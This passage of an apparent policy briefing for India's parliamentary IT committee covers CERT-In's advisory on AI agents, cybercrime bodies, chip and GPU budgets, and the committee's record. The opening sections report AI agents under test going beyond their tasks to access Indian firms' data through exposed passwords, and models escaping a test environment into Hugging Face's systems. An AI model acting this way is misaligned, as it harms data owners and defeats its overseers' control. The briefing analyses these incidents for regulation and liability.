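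India already has agencies that respond to attacks and a helpline for fraud victims. But most of these services act only after a victim notices something wrong, and none of the organisations that the companies' agents entered had noticed. The review could do the most good by working out who must report such intrusions and who pays for the damage.

### What CERT-In found

CERT-In rated the advisory, titled "AI Agents as Attack Vectors" on its *Advisories* page, "critical". Several AI companies had told CERT-In that models they were evaluating on the internet had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached Indian systems. The models read business records, including personal data, using passwords and settings that the organisations had left exposed. The AI companies discovered this when they reviewed their own tests.

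CERT-In therefore knows only about companies that looked for such behaviour and chose to report it, so the real number of intrusions could be much higher than its count. The agency named no company or victim and gave no total, but the committee could ask for the count in private.

It is also unclear how badly the agents misbehaved. If they exceeded their authorisation by ignoring an instruction, this would be an Indian case of the loss of control that the AI Governance Guidelines warn about. If they did so because the tester never set clear limits, the problem would be careless testing.

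A case abroad in July is better documented. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* that two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. CERT-In has not linked the Indian incidents to the Hugging Face case.

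CERT-In found the criminal campaign through its own searches. The attackers used publicly available AI tools made for security testing, which cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. Victims who fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered a larger attack within days.

The weaknesses were ordinary in all the incidents. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) lists passwords and keys left in source code, configuration files and the history of public code repositories. This is mildly encouraging, because organisations have known for years how to fix such mistakes. But the mistakes still happen, and an agent that can search thousands of systems at once makes each forgotten password more dangerous.

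### The precautions, and whether anyone has to take them

CERT-In asked AI developers to keep tests apart from live systems, limit agents' access to the network and use fake passwords in tests. It also asked them to give each run of an agent its own short-lived identity, keep logs that nobody can alter without detection, and stop agents from reusing other people's passwords. If something goes wrong, CERT-In wants developers to promptly tell it and the affected organisation.

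Organisations that confirm an intrusion should treat their systems as compromised until a forensic check clears them. Kanchwala also advises businesses in general to search code and configuration files for exposed passwords, replace any that have leaked, remove unused applications and give cloud accounts no more access than they need.

Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reported that security companies mostly agreed. An executive at Acronis pointed out that an intruder with a valid password may not set off an alarm. One at Trellix advised companies buying AI-powered defences to demand evidence that the product can spot this kind of misuse. Security firms gain when customers are worried, but Trellix's advice would make their own products harder to sell. Another executive wanted a person to approve any consequential or irreversible action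 an agent takes. That would protect a company from its own agents but not from an outsider's.

CERT-In's October advisory, which described real cases, followed two earlier documents. In April, CERT-In issued a high-severity warning about AI-driven attacks, which OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) classed as a hazard because there was no specific incident to record. On 25 May, CERT-In (2026) issued a 38-page blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks.

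None of this guidance is strictly binding. Khaitan & Co (2026), writing about an earlier advisory, explained that CERT-In's advisories lack the legal force of the directions it issued in April 2022, but that regulators increasingly treat the most serious ones as a standard. CERT-In has sometimes required organisations to show that they followed them. A commentary on the legal analysis site Mondaq makes much the same point about the blueprint. A bank with a compliance department will probably follow the guidance anyway, but a small manufacturer may never read the advisory, and a foreign AI laboratory with no office in India has little reason to fear an inspection.

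### Who does what

Cybersecurity and cybercrime belong to different ministries. CERT-In, which is part of MeitY, deals with attacks on computer systems. It collects reports, analyses incidents, warns other organisations and coordinates the response, but it does not prosecute anyone. It also houses a team for the financial sector.

The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) is part of the Home Ministry. It helps state police forces, which carry out most investigations, share information and trace offenders who work across state borders. It also runs the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal, where people can report any cybercrime, and the system behind 1930, the helpline for financial fraud.

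The 1930 helpline is meant to block stolen money quickly. Suppose a retired teacher in Jaipur realises at noon that she has sent Rs 2 lakh to a fraudster. She calls 1930, and an operator enters the transaction in a system that connects police with banks. Her bank alerts the bank that received the money, and that bank blocks whatever is left. If the fraudster has already sent half of it elsewhere, the alert goes on to the bank that received that half. If she waits until the evening to call, the money may have passed through several accounts and been withdrawn as cash.

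Under CERT-In's 2022 directions, companies, data centres, intermediaries and government bodies have a separate duty to report listed types of incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them or being told of them. The list includes unauthorised access to systems and data, and attacks on AI systems. Organisations must also keep logs for 180 days. Failing to comply can bring up to a year in prison, a fine of up to Rs 1 crore, or both.

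India's six-hour reporting deadline is strict by international standards. The European Union's data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach. But India's deadline didn't help with the agents that the AI companies were testing, because it started only when the companies told their victims. It may also have been too slow for the criminal campaign, since an attack that takes a few hours can be over before an on-time report arrives. The duty is still worth keeping because CERT-In could use the report to warn the next target, but a shorter deadline would mostly produce worse reports.

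The IT committee oversees MeitY but not the Home Ministry, whose own standing committee covers I4C. The IT committee can still invite Home Ministry officials, as it has before. If it questions only MeitY, it will hear mostly about attacks on networks and very little about what happens to the teacher's money.

### AI on the government's side

Officials have told the committee about several uses of AI against cybercrime but have offered little evidence that they work. The March 2026 report on AI by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology includes MeitY's account of the CyberGuard AI Hackathon, which the IndiaAI Mission launched with I4C in October 2024. Entrants were to build tools that process ordinary language and guide people through filing a complaint on the national portal.

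This is a sensible use of AI, because frightened people describe crimes badly and a complaint in the wrong category can be delayed during the hours that matter most. But the only result MeitY gave was that the competition had drawn 263 responses. To judge a tool from the competition, the committee would need to know how often the tool sorts complaints correctly, in which languages, and whether it helps police act sooner.

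MeitY also told the committee that banks use AI to monitor transactions in real time and detect fraud. One difficult part of detecting fraud is finding "mule accounts", which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. The owner may be an accomplice, or a student who rented out an account for a few thousand rupees. In December 2024 the RBI announced MuleHunter.AI, a tool that looks for such accounts, and said the results of a pilot at two large public-sector banks had been encouraging.

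That is weak evidence without error rates. The tool doesn't help much if it misses most mule accounts, and it will lock honest people out of their money if it flags too many legitimate ones. Small traders in India have already had accounts frozen because a customer paid them with stolen funds. The committee could ask how many of the flagged accounts turned out to be mules, how much money banks stopped as a result, and how long wrongly flagged customers waited. National recovery figures are low enough to leave plenty of room for improvement, but they don't show how well the tool works.

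### What the Home Affairs committee recommended

Parliament's Standing Committee on Home Affairs presented a report on cybercrime on 20 August 2025. *Cyber Crime* (Pajnoo, 2025) summarises it for PRS. The committee found that India's cybercrime laws are spread across several statutes, which makes them harder for police and courts to apply. It wanted a single law with strong penalties, and a dedicated task force to investigate cybercrime.

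The members also recommended harsher penalties under the IT Act and a duty for intermediaries to compensate people harmed by their inaction. Many offences under the Act are bailable and carry low penalties, and it has no provision for such compensation. Unlike longer prison terms for fraudsters in another country, a duty to compensate would give platforms a direct financial reason to remove fraudulent advertisements.

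Other proposals concerned the obstacles that investigators face:

- Several states have withdrawn their general consent for the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the national investigative agency, to work within their borders. The members wanted it to be able to pursue cybercrime without that consent.
- Foreign companies often hold the evidence, and no Indian law makes them hand it over in time. The members asked for enforceable arrangements and a unit working round the clock with foreign agencies.
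- Mule accounts survive despite banks' identity checks. The members suggested that banks explore software that spots unusual typing or mouse movements.
- The RBI had told banks to move their websites to addresses ending in ".bank.in" by October 2025, so that customers could recognise fakes. The members found that no bank had finished.

The practical suggestions have made more progress than the legal ones. The large banks have since moved to the new addresses. In December 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the CBI to investigate "digital arrest" scams, in which callers pose as police officers and frighten people into paying. It asked states that had withheld consent to give it for these cases, and asked the RBI why banks were not using AI to identify mule accounts. The members also proposed watermarking all content, and the February 2026 rules on deepfakes include a similar but narrower requirement.

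The report may deserve only some of the credit for these steps, which had other causes too. The single cybercrime law does not seem to have got far. A new statute could bring scattered offences together and remove contradictions, but it would not train police to trace payments. Adding the missing duties to the IT Act might be quicker, and the IT committee is well placed to press for that because MeitY administers the Act.

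### Money and staff

The IT committee itself addressed cybersecurity in its report on MeitY's budget, presented on 16 March 2026. Members worried that underfunding could hold back cybersecurity, according to The CSR Journal's *Parliament Panel Flags Cybersecurity in Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology Budget*. They asked for an update on extra posts at CERT-In and recommended strengthening the Data Protection Board, the regulator for India's data protection law. They also wanted to be sure a shortage of funds would not hamper the National Informatics Centre, which runs much of the government's digital infrastructure.

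MeitY's total budget fell by 17 per cent, from Rs 26,026 crore in 2025-26 to Rs 21,633 crore in 2026-27. The ministry attributed the fall to the end of a large subsidy for electronics manufacturers, so it isn't evidence that the government cut cybersecurity spending.

The government's Press Information Bureau gives the cybersecurity allocation for 2025-26 as Rs 782 crore. Indians reported losing about 29 times as much to cybercrime in 2025. The comparison is rough, because much of that money went to investment scams that CERT-In could not have stopped however many engineers it had. But it suggests that a modest increase in the allocation could pay for itself if it prevented a small share of the losses.

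Staff posts may matter more than the total. CERT-In now has to examine disclosures from AI companies, search for attackers who work through the night with several agents at once, and help victims who didn't know they had been attacked. MeitY's reply to the March report was due in June. The committee can ask how many of the extra posts now exist, how many are filled, and how many of the people in them can analyse an AI agent's logs.

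### Who answers for an AI agent?

Suppose a foreign AI company is testing an agent, and the agent finds an exposed password and reads patient records at a hospital in Nagpur. The company discovers this a month later and tells CERT-In and the hospital.

The hospital must now report the incident within six hours. It is less certain whether the company had to report it. The 2022 directions are broad enough to cover a company that notices its own agent breaking in, but CERT-In called the October disclosures "voluntary", which suggests it did not consider them legally required.

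The hospital might not tell the patients about a breach. The data protection law will require it to do so only from May 2027, under the timetable that the government published in November 2025.

Compensation is even harder. Section 43 of the IT Act makes a person who enters a computer without permission liable for the damage. An agent is not a legal person, so the hospital would have to claim against the company, which would reply that it never told the agent to enter the hospital's computer. The hospital has a reasonable case, because section 43 doesn't require bad intent. A prosecution would probably fail, since the matching criminal offence requires dishonesty or fraud.

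The patients may have a clearer claim against the hospital that left a password exposed than against the company whose agent used it. Section 43A makes a company pay if its negligent security causes someone a loss, and MeitY told the committee that the rules under this section provide interim accountability for AI systems that handle personal data.

MeitY maintains, and has told the committee, that the IT Act is "technology-neutral" and applies to AI as it does to any other computer system. That works well when a criminal uses an AI tool, because the criminal's intent is what counts, but less well when an AI agent does something its user didn't intend. If a business bought an agent and an employee gave it a badly worded task, the developer, the business and the employee could all blame one another.

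The committee could recommend that developers report any unauthorised access by their own agents within the same six-hour limit that applies to victims. But a developer that expects a penalty for every disclosure may stop reviewing its logs, and those reviews are the only reason anyone knows about the October cases. A better rule would exempt developers from fines if they report promptly, still let victims claim compensation, and penalise only companies that find an intrusion and hide it. CERT-In would also need some way to check compliance, such as the power to inspect a developer's test logs, but it probably could not use that power on a laboratory in California without help from the American authorities.

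## What will the committee examine on chips, data centres and computing power?

India imports the processors that train and run AI models, and in October 2026 some Indian companies were waiting three to six months for them. Chip supply affects which models Indian companies can build and which ones the government can test itself, so it makes sense for the committee to review semiconductors, data centres and high-performance computing in the same year as AI safety.

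The chip programme's budget rose, although the committee's March 2026 report on MeitY's shrinking budget pointed to large cuts to AI and chips. The bigger problem is that MeitY has been slow to spend the money it already had. On AI, the committee could learn most by asking how many of the processors in the government's subsidised scheme are running, and for whom.

### Why testing a model takes hardware

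Training a large model can take thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) running for weeks. A company that cannot get them can adapt a foreign model instead, but it then inherits many of the original developer's decisions about data and safeguards.

Testing takes fewer GPUs, and how much they help depends on whether the tester can get the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately, alter it and try to break its safeguards. Others keep them on their own servers, so an outside tester can usually only send questions and read the answers.

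More GPUs would help the IndiaAI Safety Institute examine Indian models and foreign ones with published weights. To examine closed models, including most of the strongest American ones, the institute also needs the developer's cooperation or a law that requires it.

### What the committee found in the budget

*Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), the twenty-fourth report of the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the figures below in crores of rupees. The government revises each year's budget partway through, usually downwards if a ministry is spending slowly.

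| | 2025-26 budget | 2025-26 revised | Spent by 31 December 2025 | 2026-27 request | 2026-27 budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of MeitY | 26,026 | 20,233 | 13,049 | 28,169 | 21,633 |
| Production incentives, mostly for phones | 9,000 | 7,000 | 3,881 | 1,400 | 1,527 |
| Chip and display programme | 7,000 | 4,300 | 2,886 | 13,000 | 8,000 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 2,000 | 800 | 257 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
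| Semi-Conductor Laboratory | 500 | 445 | 320 | 465 | 420 |

Members were concerned that MeitY had failed to persuade the finance ministry to give it the money it wanted. They pointed to cuts of 50 per cent to the IndiaAI Mission, Rs 5,000 crore to the chip and display programme, and 16 per cent to the Semi-Conductor Laboratory, a government chip facility in Mohali, Punjab.

The last figure is the gap between what MeitY requested for 2026-27 and what it got. The programme still got Rs 1,000 crore more than in the previous year's budget, and the government set aside another Rs 1,000 crore for its successor.

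The cut to the laboratory's budget is also less serious than it looks. MeitY itself asked for less than the year before, and the chip programme's separate allocation for modernising the laboratory rose from Rs 400 crore to Rs 900 crore. Together, the laboratory's budget and the modernisation allocation grew by 47 per cent. But MeitY had spent none of the 2025-26 modernisation money by the end of December, so a larger allocation may not make much difference.

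### Does the ministry's explanation hold?

MeitY's total budget fell by Rs 4,393 crore because the subsidy for large electronics manufacturers ended. Production incentives fell by Rs 7,473 crore, while the rest of the ministry's budget grew by about 18 per cent.

The ministry's explanation for the IndiaAI Mission's slow spending is weaker. MeitY told the committee that the Mission had spent its early period setting up institutions and writing guidelines, and that work had since sped up. That is plausible for the first year, when the Mission spent Rs 19 crore. But even if the Mission spent its full revised budget for 2025-26 and spends its full budget for 2026-27, it will have used less than 18 per cent of its five-year total by March 2027, three years after the Cabinet approved it.

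The Mission's budget was halved partly because of this slow start. PRS Legislative Research compares the 2026-27 budget with the revised figures for 2025-26, which are closer to what the ministry could spend. On that basis, the Mission's budget rises by 25 per cent, the chip programme's by 86 per cent and MeitY's total by 7 per cent.

For chips, MeitY blamed legal agreements. The government pays its share of a plant as the company puts in its own money, and only after the company has met certain conditions and signed an agreement. This is a sensible precaution against funding plants that are never finished. MeitY's explanation also fits the recent figures, because spending rose from Rs 638 crore in all of 2024-25 to Rs 2,886 crore in the first nine months of 2025-26.

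The delays don't explain why MeitY keeps asking for so much, because the ministry knew about them when it requested Rs 13,000 crore, about four and a half times what it had spent in those nine months. The finance ministry takes past spending into account, so it had good reason to offer less.

In response, the committee told MeitY to "streamline the R&D needs of the industry" to get more chip funding, but unsigned agreements had caused the delay, not a lack of research. It would have been more useful to ask for a list of the plants, the conditions each company still had to meet, and when it expected its first payment.

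### Five chip plants, and a much larger second programme

Making a chip takes two main stages. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds the circuits on a thin disc of silicon or a similar material. A packaging plant then cuts the disc into individual chips, seals them and tests them.

India has approved 12 plants, with planned investment of about Rs 1.64 lakh crore (Rs 1.64 trillion). Nine are for packaging, according to Prokerala's *Centre approves 'Semicon 2.0' with Rs 1,27,500 crore outlay* (2026). The others are a silicon fab, a fab for silicon carbide chips and a plant for tiny LED displays.

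*PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that five of the 12 were in commercial production by 17 September 2026. Three of them, run by Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi, had started earlier. Modi inaugurated production at the other two, CDIL in Mohali and Suchi Semicon, that day (Kumar, 2026, *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units*). The government can fairly claim this as a success, since Vaishnaw had forecast in July that five plants would be working by the end of the year (IANS, 2026, *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end*).

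However, all five are packaging plants. *India's chip push* (Firoz, 2026) reports that the silicon fab Tata Electronics is building with Taiwan's Powerchip in Dholera, Gujarat, won approval in February 2024. MeitY budgeted almost Rs 5,000 crore for silicon fabs over the three years from April 2023. By the end of December 2025 it had paid out Rs 33 lakh, less than 0.01 per cent of that budget.

These plants will also do little to ease the shortage of GPUs. The government expects their chips to go into appliances, cars, power equipment, telecommunications and aerospace, and does not mention AI processors. India may produce its own AI chips sooner through design, since an Indian company can design one and pay a foreign fab to make it. The government's scheme for chip designers supports 24 projects and has given 105 companies access to design software. Companies have also sent 23 finished designs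 to fabs, according to The Hitavada's *India approved 12 chip manufacturing projects* (2026). But MeitY spent only Rs 22 crore of the scheme's Rs 200 crore budget in the first nine months of 2025-26, and the next budget halved the allocation.

The Cabinet approved a second programme, Semicon 2.0, on 15 July 2026, with Rs 1,27,500 crore (Rs 1.275 trillion), compared with Rs 76,000 crore for the first. Prokerala's *India approves 12 chip projects with investment commitments* (2026) lists the six areas it covers: design, equipment and materials, fabs, advanced packaging, research, and training. In September, Vaishnaw announced investment commitments of $12 billion but did not name the companies, which still needed approval from their boards and shareholders (Sahoo, *India Received Investment Commitments Of $12 billion Under Semicon 2.0*, 2026).

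Semicon 2.0 has money and promises, but the companies have yet to commit publicly. The first programme paid out about Rs 4,200 crore between April 2023 and December 2025, or roughly 5.5 per cent of its total budget. The committee could ask how MeitY has changed its agreements so that the second programme doesn't take as long.

### How many subsidised GPUs are in use?

Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies buy GPUs and rent them out by the hour, and the government subsidises the rent for approved start-ups, researchers and others. By March 2026 the reported total was 38,231 GPUs, with 20,000 more promised. An official fact-sheet in June listed more than 45,000 GPUs.

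Users pay a subsidised rate of about Rs 65 an hour for each GPU, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that suppliers' lowest bids averaged nearly Rs 115 over the first three rounds, and about Rs 140 for Nvidia's H100, a popular AI chip. A start-up renting 64 GPUs for 30 days would pay about Rs 30 lakh at the subsidised rate and more than twice that at the H100 bid price.

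These totals count GPUs that companies have agreed to supply, not GPUs in use. In August the government told the Lok Sabha it had approved 237 projects for 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep 38,231 GPUs busy for only about ten days. The government listed the 20 Indian foundation models separately, and if the total excludes their training, actual use could be much higher. Even so, the figure is low enough that the committee should ask for the full number.

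A senior official acknowledged in October that there was "not enough uptake" of GPUs in India. The government therefore planned to encourage the suppliers to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. But two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described companies that could afford GPUs and still couldn't get them. Juspay, a payments company, had been told to wait three to six months. An investor said a three- or four-month delay could set an engineering team back a whole quarter.

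Both accounts may be right. Juspay wants more GPUs allocated to it and can pay for them, while the government scheme rents out time to applicants it has approved. Some of the scheme's chips, such as Intel's Gaudi 2, may not work well with software written for Nvidia's, and some of the promised GPUs may not have been installed yet. MeitY could settle the question by publishing the number of GPUs installed, the hours available and the hours used for each supplier. If the suppliers start selling abroad, the committee could also ask whether Indian users will get priority.

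The next round of bidding shifts the risk of idle hardware to taxpayers. The government plans to add 10,000 GPUs and buy five years of time on them, then pass that time on to users as they apply. If demand stays weak, taxpayers will pay for the unused time. Buying every hour at the earlier average price would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Rs 4,563 crore the Mission allotted to computing for its full five years. The government should get a lower price for such a long commitment, and users will presumably pay back some of the cost.

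Sahdev objects to spending so much of the Mission's money on computing. He argues that the price of computing falls without public help and GPUs go out of date within a few years, whereas nobody else will pay to collect good data in India's many languages. This is a strong argument against fixing a price for five years, but a weaker one against any subsidy now, because a company that needs GPUs this year gains little from cheaper ones in 2030. The committee could suggest shorter contracts, or a price that falls as newer chips arrive.

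Safety testing would need only a small part of this capacity. At Rs 65 per GPU per hour, running 64 GPUs all year would cost about Rs 3.6 crore. That is nearly all of the safety pillar's annual share of the Mission's funds, but less than 0.1 per cent of the Mission's computing budget. The government has ordered a large AI computer for a state data centre in Delhi, and MeitY's targets include 3,000 "sovereign" GPUs. Reserving some time on government machines would let the Safety Institute run sensitive tests without using a private supplier.

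### Tariffs on chips

The committee has also considered whether India should be free to tax imported electronics. On 2 December 2025, it presented a report on the Information Technology Agreement, a World Trade Organisation (WTO) pact under which members charge no customs duty on listed products, including semiconductors, computers and telecommunications equipment. India joined the first version, ITA-1, but did not sign the 2015 expansion, ITA-2. Dubey praised the decision not to sign in June 2026, according to *Make in India*.

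According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, the committee thought that ITA-1 had exposed Indian manufacturers to foreign competition too early, leaving India dependent on imports from countries such as China and with an industry that assembled products instead of making the parts. But ITA-1 has no exit clause, and other countries could retaliate if India left. Instead of withdrawal, the committee recommended a high-level group of ministries to study the agreement's effects, non-tariff measures in the meantime, complaints to the WTO about predatory pricing, and bilateral trade deals.

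Supporters of protection argue that a new factory has higher costs than an established foreign one and may close before it can catch up. India's phone industry gives this some support. Annual production rose from Rs 18,000 crore in 2014-15 to Rs 6.27 lakh crore in 2025-26, with import duties and large subsidies in place. But Menon (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, finds that Indian electronics production still focuses on final assembly, with limited manufacture of the components that add more value. If phone makers mostly assemble even with protection, zero duty on chips is unlikely to be the main reason other manufacturers do the same.

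A tariff on chips would also work against the IndiaAI Mission by making imported GPUs more expensive. The government would have to either pay a larger subsidy or charge start-ups more. The committee also wanted accredited laboratories to test and certify all imported devices, because hidden software could spy on users. This is reasonable for telecommunications equipment, but requiring it for every GPU server could lengthen companies' already months-long wait, unless laboratories tested one unit of each model instead of every shipment.

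### Data centres, supercomputers, quantum computing and e-waste

The committee is likely to look again at a tax holiday in the 2026-27 budget. Until 2047, foreign companies will pay no tax on cloud services they sell to customers worldwide from data centres in India. In its budget report, the committee listed the holiday among its concerns, along with the power and water data centres consume, and asked MeitY to consult environmentalists and budget experts.

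The tax holiday should attract investment, but a data centre in India doesn't have to serve Indian AI companies. It may even compete with them, since larger companies could take up the available space and power before smaller ones can get GPUs. The committee could ask for each large site's expected dry-season water use and electricity source, which would be more useful than a national average.

High-performance computing includes machines that forecast weather and simulate new materials, as well as those that train AI. India's National Supercomputing Mission has deployed 40 supercomputers, according to *India Expands Supercomputing to Boost AI, Weather, and Scientific Research* (Mehta, 2026). That number doesn't show how much AI capacity they add, because many scientific machines have few GPUs.

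MeitY pays for its share of this work from a research budget that also covers quantum technologies. It requested Rs 2,000 crore for 2026-27 and got Rs 1,248 crore. It told the committee this was enough for the first two or three quarters, and said the main obstacle was a lack of early industry support for testing and selling what researchers develop. India's main quantum programme belongs to the Department of Science and Technology, which this committee doesn't oversee. The committee may do better to focus on whether government systems are ready for quantum computers that could break today's encryption.

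In its report on the trade agreement, the committee already recommended tax benefits or subsidies for recycling e-waste, and a way to bring informal waste collectors into the formal system, where they could handle toxic materials more safely. AI will add to this waste, because Sahdev estimates that a GPU is close to scrap after about eight years. MeitY could deal with some of it by requiring suppliers, in its own GPU contracts, to resell or recycle the chips they retire.

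## How much do this committee's reviews change?

The committee chose 17 subjects for 2024-25 but reported to Parliament on only one of them before its year ended. It had reported on three more by the following March. If 2026-27 follows the same pattern, most of the new subjects will get at most one or two hearings before the next committee chooses its own.

When the committee does report, the government tends to carry out a small part of what it recommends, late and often for unrelated reasons, as happened with its inquiry into internet shutdowns. The committee has been better at getting officials to disclose unpublished facts, which is probably the most useful thing its AI review can do.

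### What happened to the 2024-25 subjects

The Lok Sabha's *Bulletin-Part II* (2024) lists six subjects for the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, five for MeitY, four for telecommunications and two for posts. The committee's first report on any of these subjects covered the management of the postal department's land and buildings, and Dubey presented it in August 2025. The committee adopted its fake-news report that September, about two weeks before its term ended, but the report did not reach Parliament until December, when the report on the Information Technology Agreement was also presented. The AI report followed on 30 March 2026.

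Most of the committee's reports were routine. Judging by their titles, the first 27 after the 2024 election seem to consist of 12 on ministries' budgets, 11 follow-ups to earlier reports and four on subjects the committee had chosen. For example, all the reports in the Lok Sabha's *Presentation of 8th to 11th Reports of Standing Committee* dealt with budgets, and the next four, in *Presentation of 12th to 15th Reports of Standing Committee*, followed up the previous round of budget reports. Budget reports have deadlines and earlier reports automatically lead to follow-ups, so the committee works on its chosen subjects in the time that remains.

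The 2024-25 committee also had less time for subject reports because the election had left it with two rounds of budgets to examine. A normal year should leave room for a few more subject reports, though far fewer than 17.

The year before, the committee had been even more ambitious. The Lok Sabha's *Bulletin-Part II* (2023) lists 34 subjects for a committee that had only until the spring 2024 election to finish them. It completed at least three, on digital payments, cable television and the postal service. It took evidence on cable television at three sittings in November and December 2023 and finished the report before the election. So the committee can work quickly when the subject is narrow and the deadline is real, but AI safety is a broad subject and missing September 2027 would have no particular consequence.

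The committee often returns to unfinished subjects. In 2025-26 it was still working on at least four from its 2024-25 list: AI, social media platforms, the quality of telephone services, and the public broadcaster Prasar Bharati. It took briefings on Prasar Bharati in January 2016, listed it as a subject in the Lok Sabha's *Bulletin-Part II* (2018), and reviewed it again in June 2026.

### Which of the new subjects are old ones

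Several of the 2026-27 subjects listed in Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026) have already come before the committee in some form.

| On the 2026-27 list | Earlier versions | Report by March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social media regulation | Hearings from February 2019; "Social and digital platforms and their regulation" in 2024-25 | None |
| Cybersecurity | Hearings in March 2021 and April 2022; "Digital and cyber crimes" in 2024-25 | None |
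| AI safety and SGI | AI "and related issues" in 2023-24 and 2024-25 | One, in March 2026 |
| Semiconductors | Electronics manufacturing in 2023-24 | None on chips alone, though the trade agreement report covers them |
| Data centres, high-performance and quantum computing, e-waste | On neither list | None |

The committee's record is worst on social media. PRS Legislative Research's log of its agendas lists Twitter (now X) as due to appear in February 2019, and Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram in March. The subject was on the agenda for nine more days up to April 2022, under slightly different titles. India has held two general elections since March 2019, and the committee has still not reported on the subject.

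The committee also scheduled five sittings on streaming services between December 2022 and December 2024, but by March 2026 it had published nothing on them.

It is hard to know why from outside. One plausible explanation is that a hearing with a famous company gets members most of the publicity they want, whereas 31 politicians from rival parties must agree on a text about censorship to produce a report. The 2026-27 committee has seven years of evidence on social media, and it might do better to write some of it up than to summon Meta again.

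The committee has done better on AI, but it still took two and a half years from first listing the subject to producing a report. During that time the government launched the IndiaAI Mission and published its AI Governance Guidelines. At the same pace, the committee would report on AI safety in spring 2029.

### What "accepted" means

The committee's action-taken reports show whether anyone acted on its recommendations. The committee itself sorts the recommendations into four groups, so it can refuse to count a vague government reply as acceptance. An appendix gives the total and percentage for each group.

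An accurate acceptance rate can still mislead readers about how much a review changed. Suppose a report on AI safety makes 20 recommendations, and the follow-up lists 12 as "accepted", three as "not pursued", three as "reply rejected" and two as "reply awaited". The acceptance rate would be 60 per cent. But several of the 12 might have asked MeitY to continue something it was already doing, while the three rejected replies might concern independent testing, compensation and the Safety Institute's budget.

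Wording also affects the acceptance rate. If the committee asks a ministry to "explore" a law, the ministry can truthfully reply that it is doing so, whereas a request for a bill by a certain date requires a yes or no. The committee also numbers its "Observations/Recommendations" together, so the total can include paragraphs that only express concern, which an official can accept without committing to any action.

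The committee sometimes labels a recommendation "not pursued" because the ministry has shown that the recommendation was mistaken, and sometimes because members have given up on it.

The process also ends after the second round. The government's final answers, such as those in the Lok Sabha's *Statements of Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology-Laid*, are not sorted, so if a ministry fails to keep a promise it made there, the committee has to notice this itself and raise it in a new inquiry.

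The best figures on whether governments carry out the recommendations they accept come from Britain. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, of University College London, followed seven House of Commons committees from 1997 to 2010. The government accepted about 40 per cent of the committees' recommendations and implemented a similar share, though those calling for large changes were less successful. The 40 per cent figure should not be applied to India, whose system is too different, but the method would work well there. A researcher could check each recommendation in this committee's reports from five years ago against what exists now.

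### Internet shutdowns, from first hearing to new rules

Enough time has passed since the committee's inquiry into internet shutdowns to judge it in that way. State governments regularly order telephone companies to cut mobile internet in a district or a whole state, to stop rumours during a riot or cheating during an exam. India has done this more often than any other democracy. In August 2019 the central government cut communications in Jammu and Kashmir, and fast mobile internet did not fully return for a year and a half.

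The committee, then chaired by the opposition politician Shashi Tharoor, scheduled evidence for September, October and November 2020. The PRS log shows officials from Bihar, Delhi and Jammu and Kashmir on the September agenda, but the October agenda left out Jammu and Kashmir, which had the longest shutdown. The committee took up its draft report on 16 November 2021, almost a year after the last scheduled hearing, and presented the final version on 1 December.

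The committee found that neither the telecommunications department nor the Home Ministry kept a record of shutdowns. The government said that police and public order are matters for the states. That was true but a weak answer, because the states were using rules that the central government had written. Telephone companies told the committee that a shutdown cost them Rs 2.45 crore an hour in each licence area, and the government had no estimate of its own.

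The committee asked for a national database of internet shutdowns, definitions of the "public emergency" and "public safety" grounds that justify them, and retired judges or other outsiders on the panels that review shutdown orders. It also wanted the government to consider blocking particular services, such as WhatsApp or Telegram, instead of the whole internet.

The replies on the database largely repeated what officials had said at the hearings. The committee reviewed them in early 2023, was dissatisfied and pressed the point again. The recommendation on blocking particular apps got further. The telecommunications department passed it to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), which cited the committee's report in a July 2023 consultation paper. That citation is about as clear as evidence of a committee's influence gets. This recommendation also worried digital rights groups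 the most, since a government that can easily switch off one app may do it more often.

Parliament then replaced the old telegraph law with the Telecommunications Act, 2023, and the government issued new shutdown rules under it in November 2024.

| What the committee asked for in 2021 | The 2024 rules |
| --- | --- |
| A national record of shutdowns | No duty to keep one, but governments must publish their orders |
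| Definitions of "public emergency" and "public safety" | None |
| Outsiders on the review panels | Senior officials only |
| Blocking of particular apps instead of whole networks | Not included |

The rules also require a shutdown order to state its reasons and the area it covers, and limit it to 15 days. These are improvements, but the committee can claim little more than having kept up the pressure. In January 2020, before the committee held its first hearing on the subject, the Supreme Court told governments in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* to publish shutdown orders. An amendment later that year set the 15-day limit.

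The committee's report also did not make states more reluctant to order internet shutdowns. The campaign group Access Now counted 106 in India in 2021 and 116 in 2023.

The new rules came just over four years after the first scheduled hearing. An AI review on that timetable would affect rules in about 2030, when the models it had discussed would be obsolete.

### Why the influence is weak

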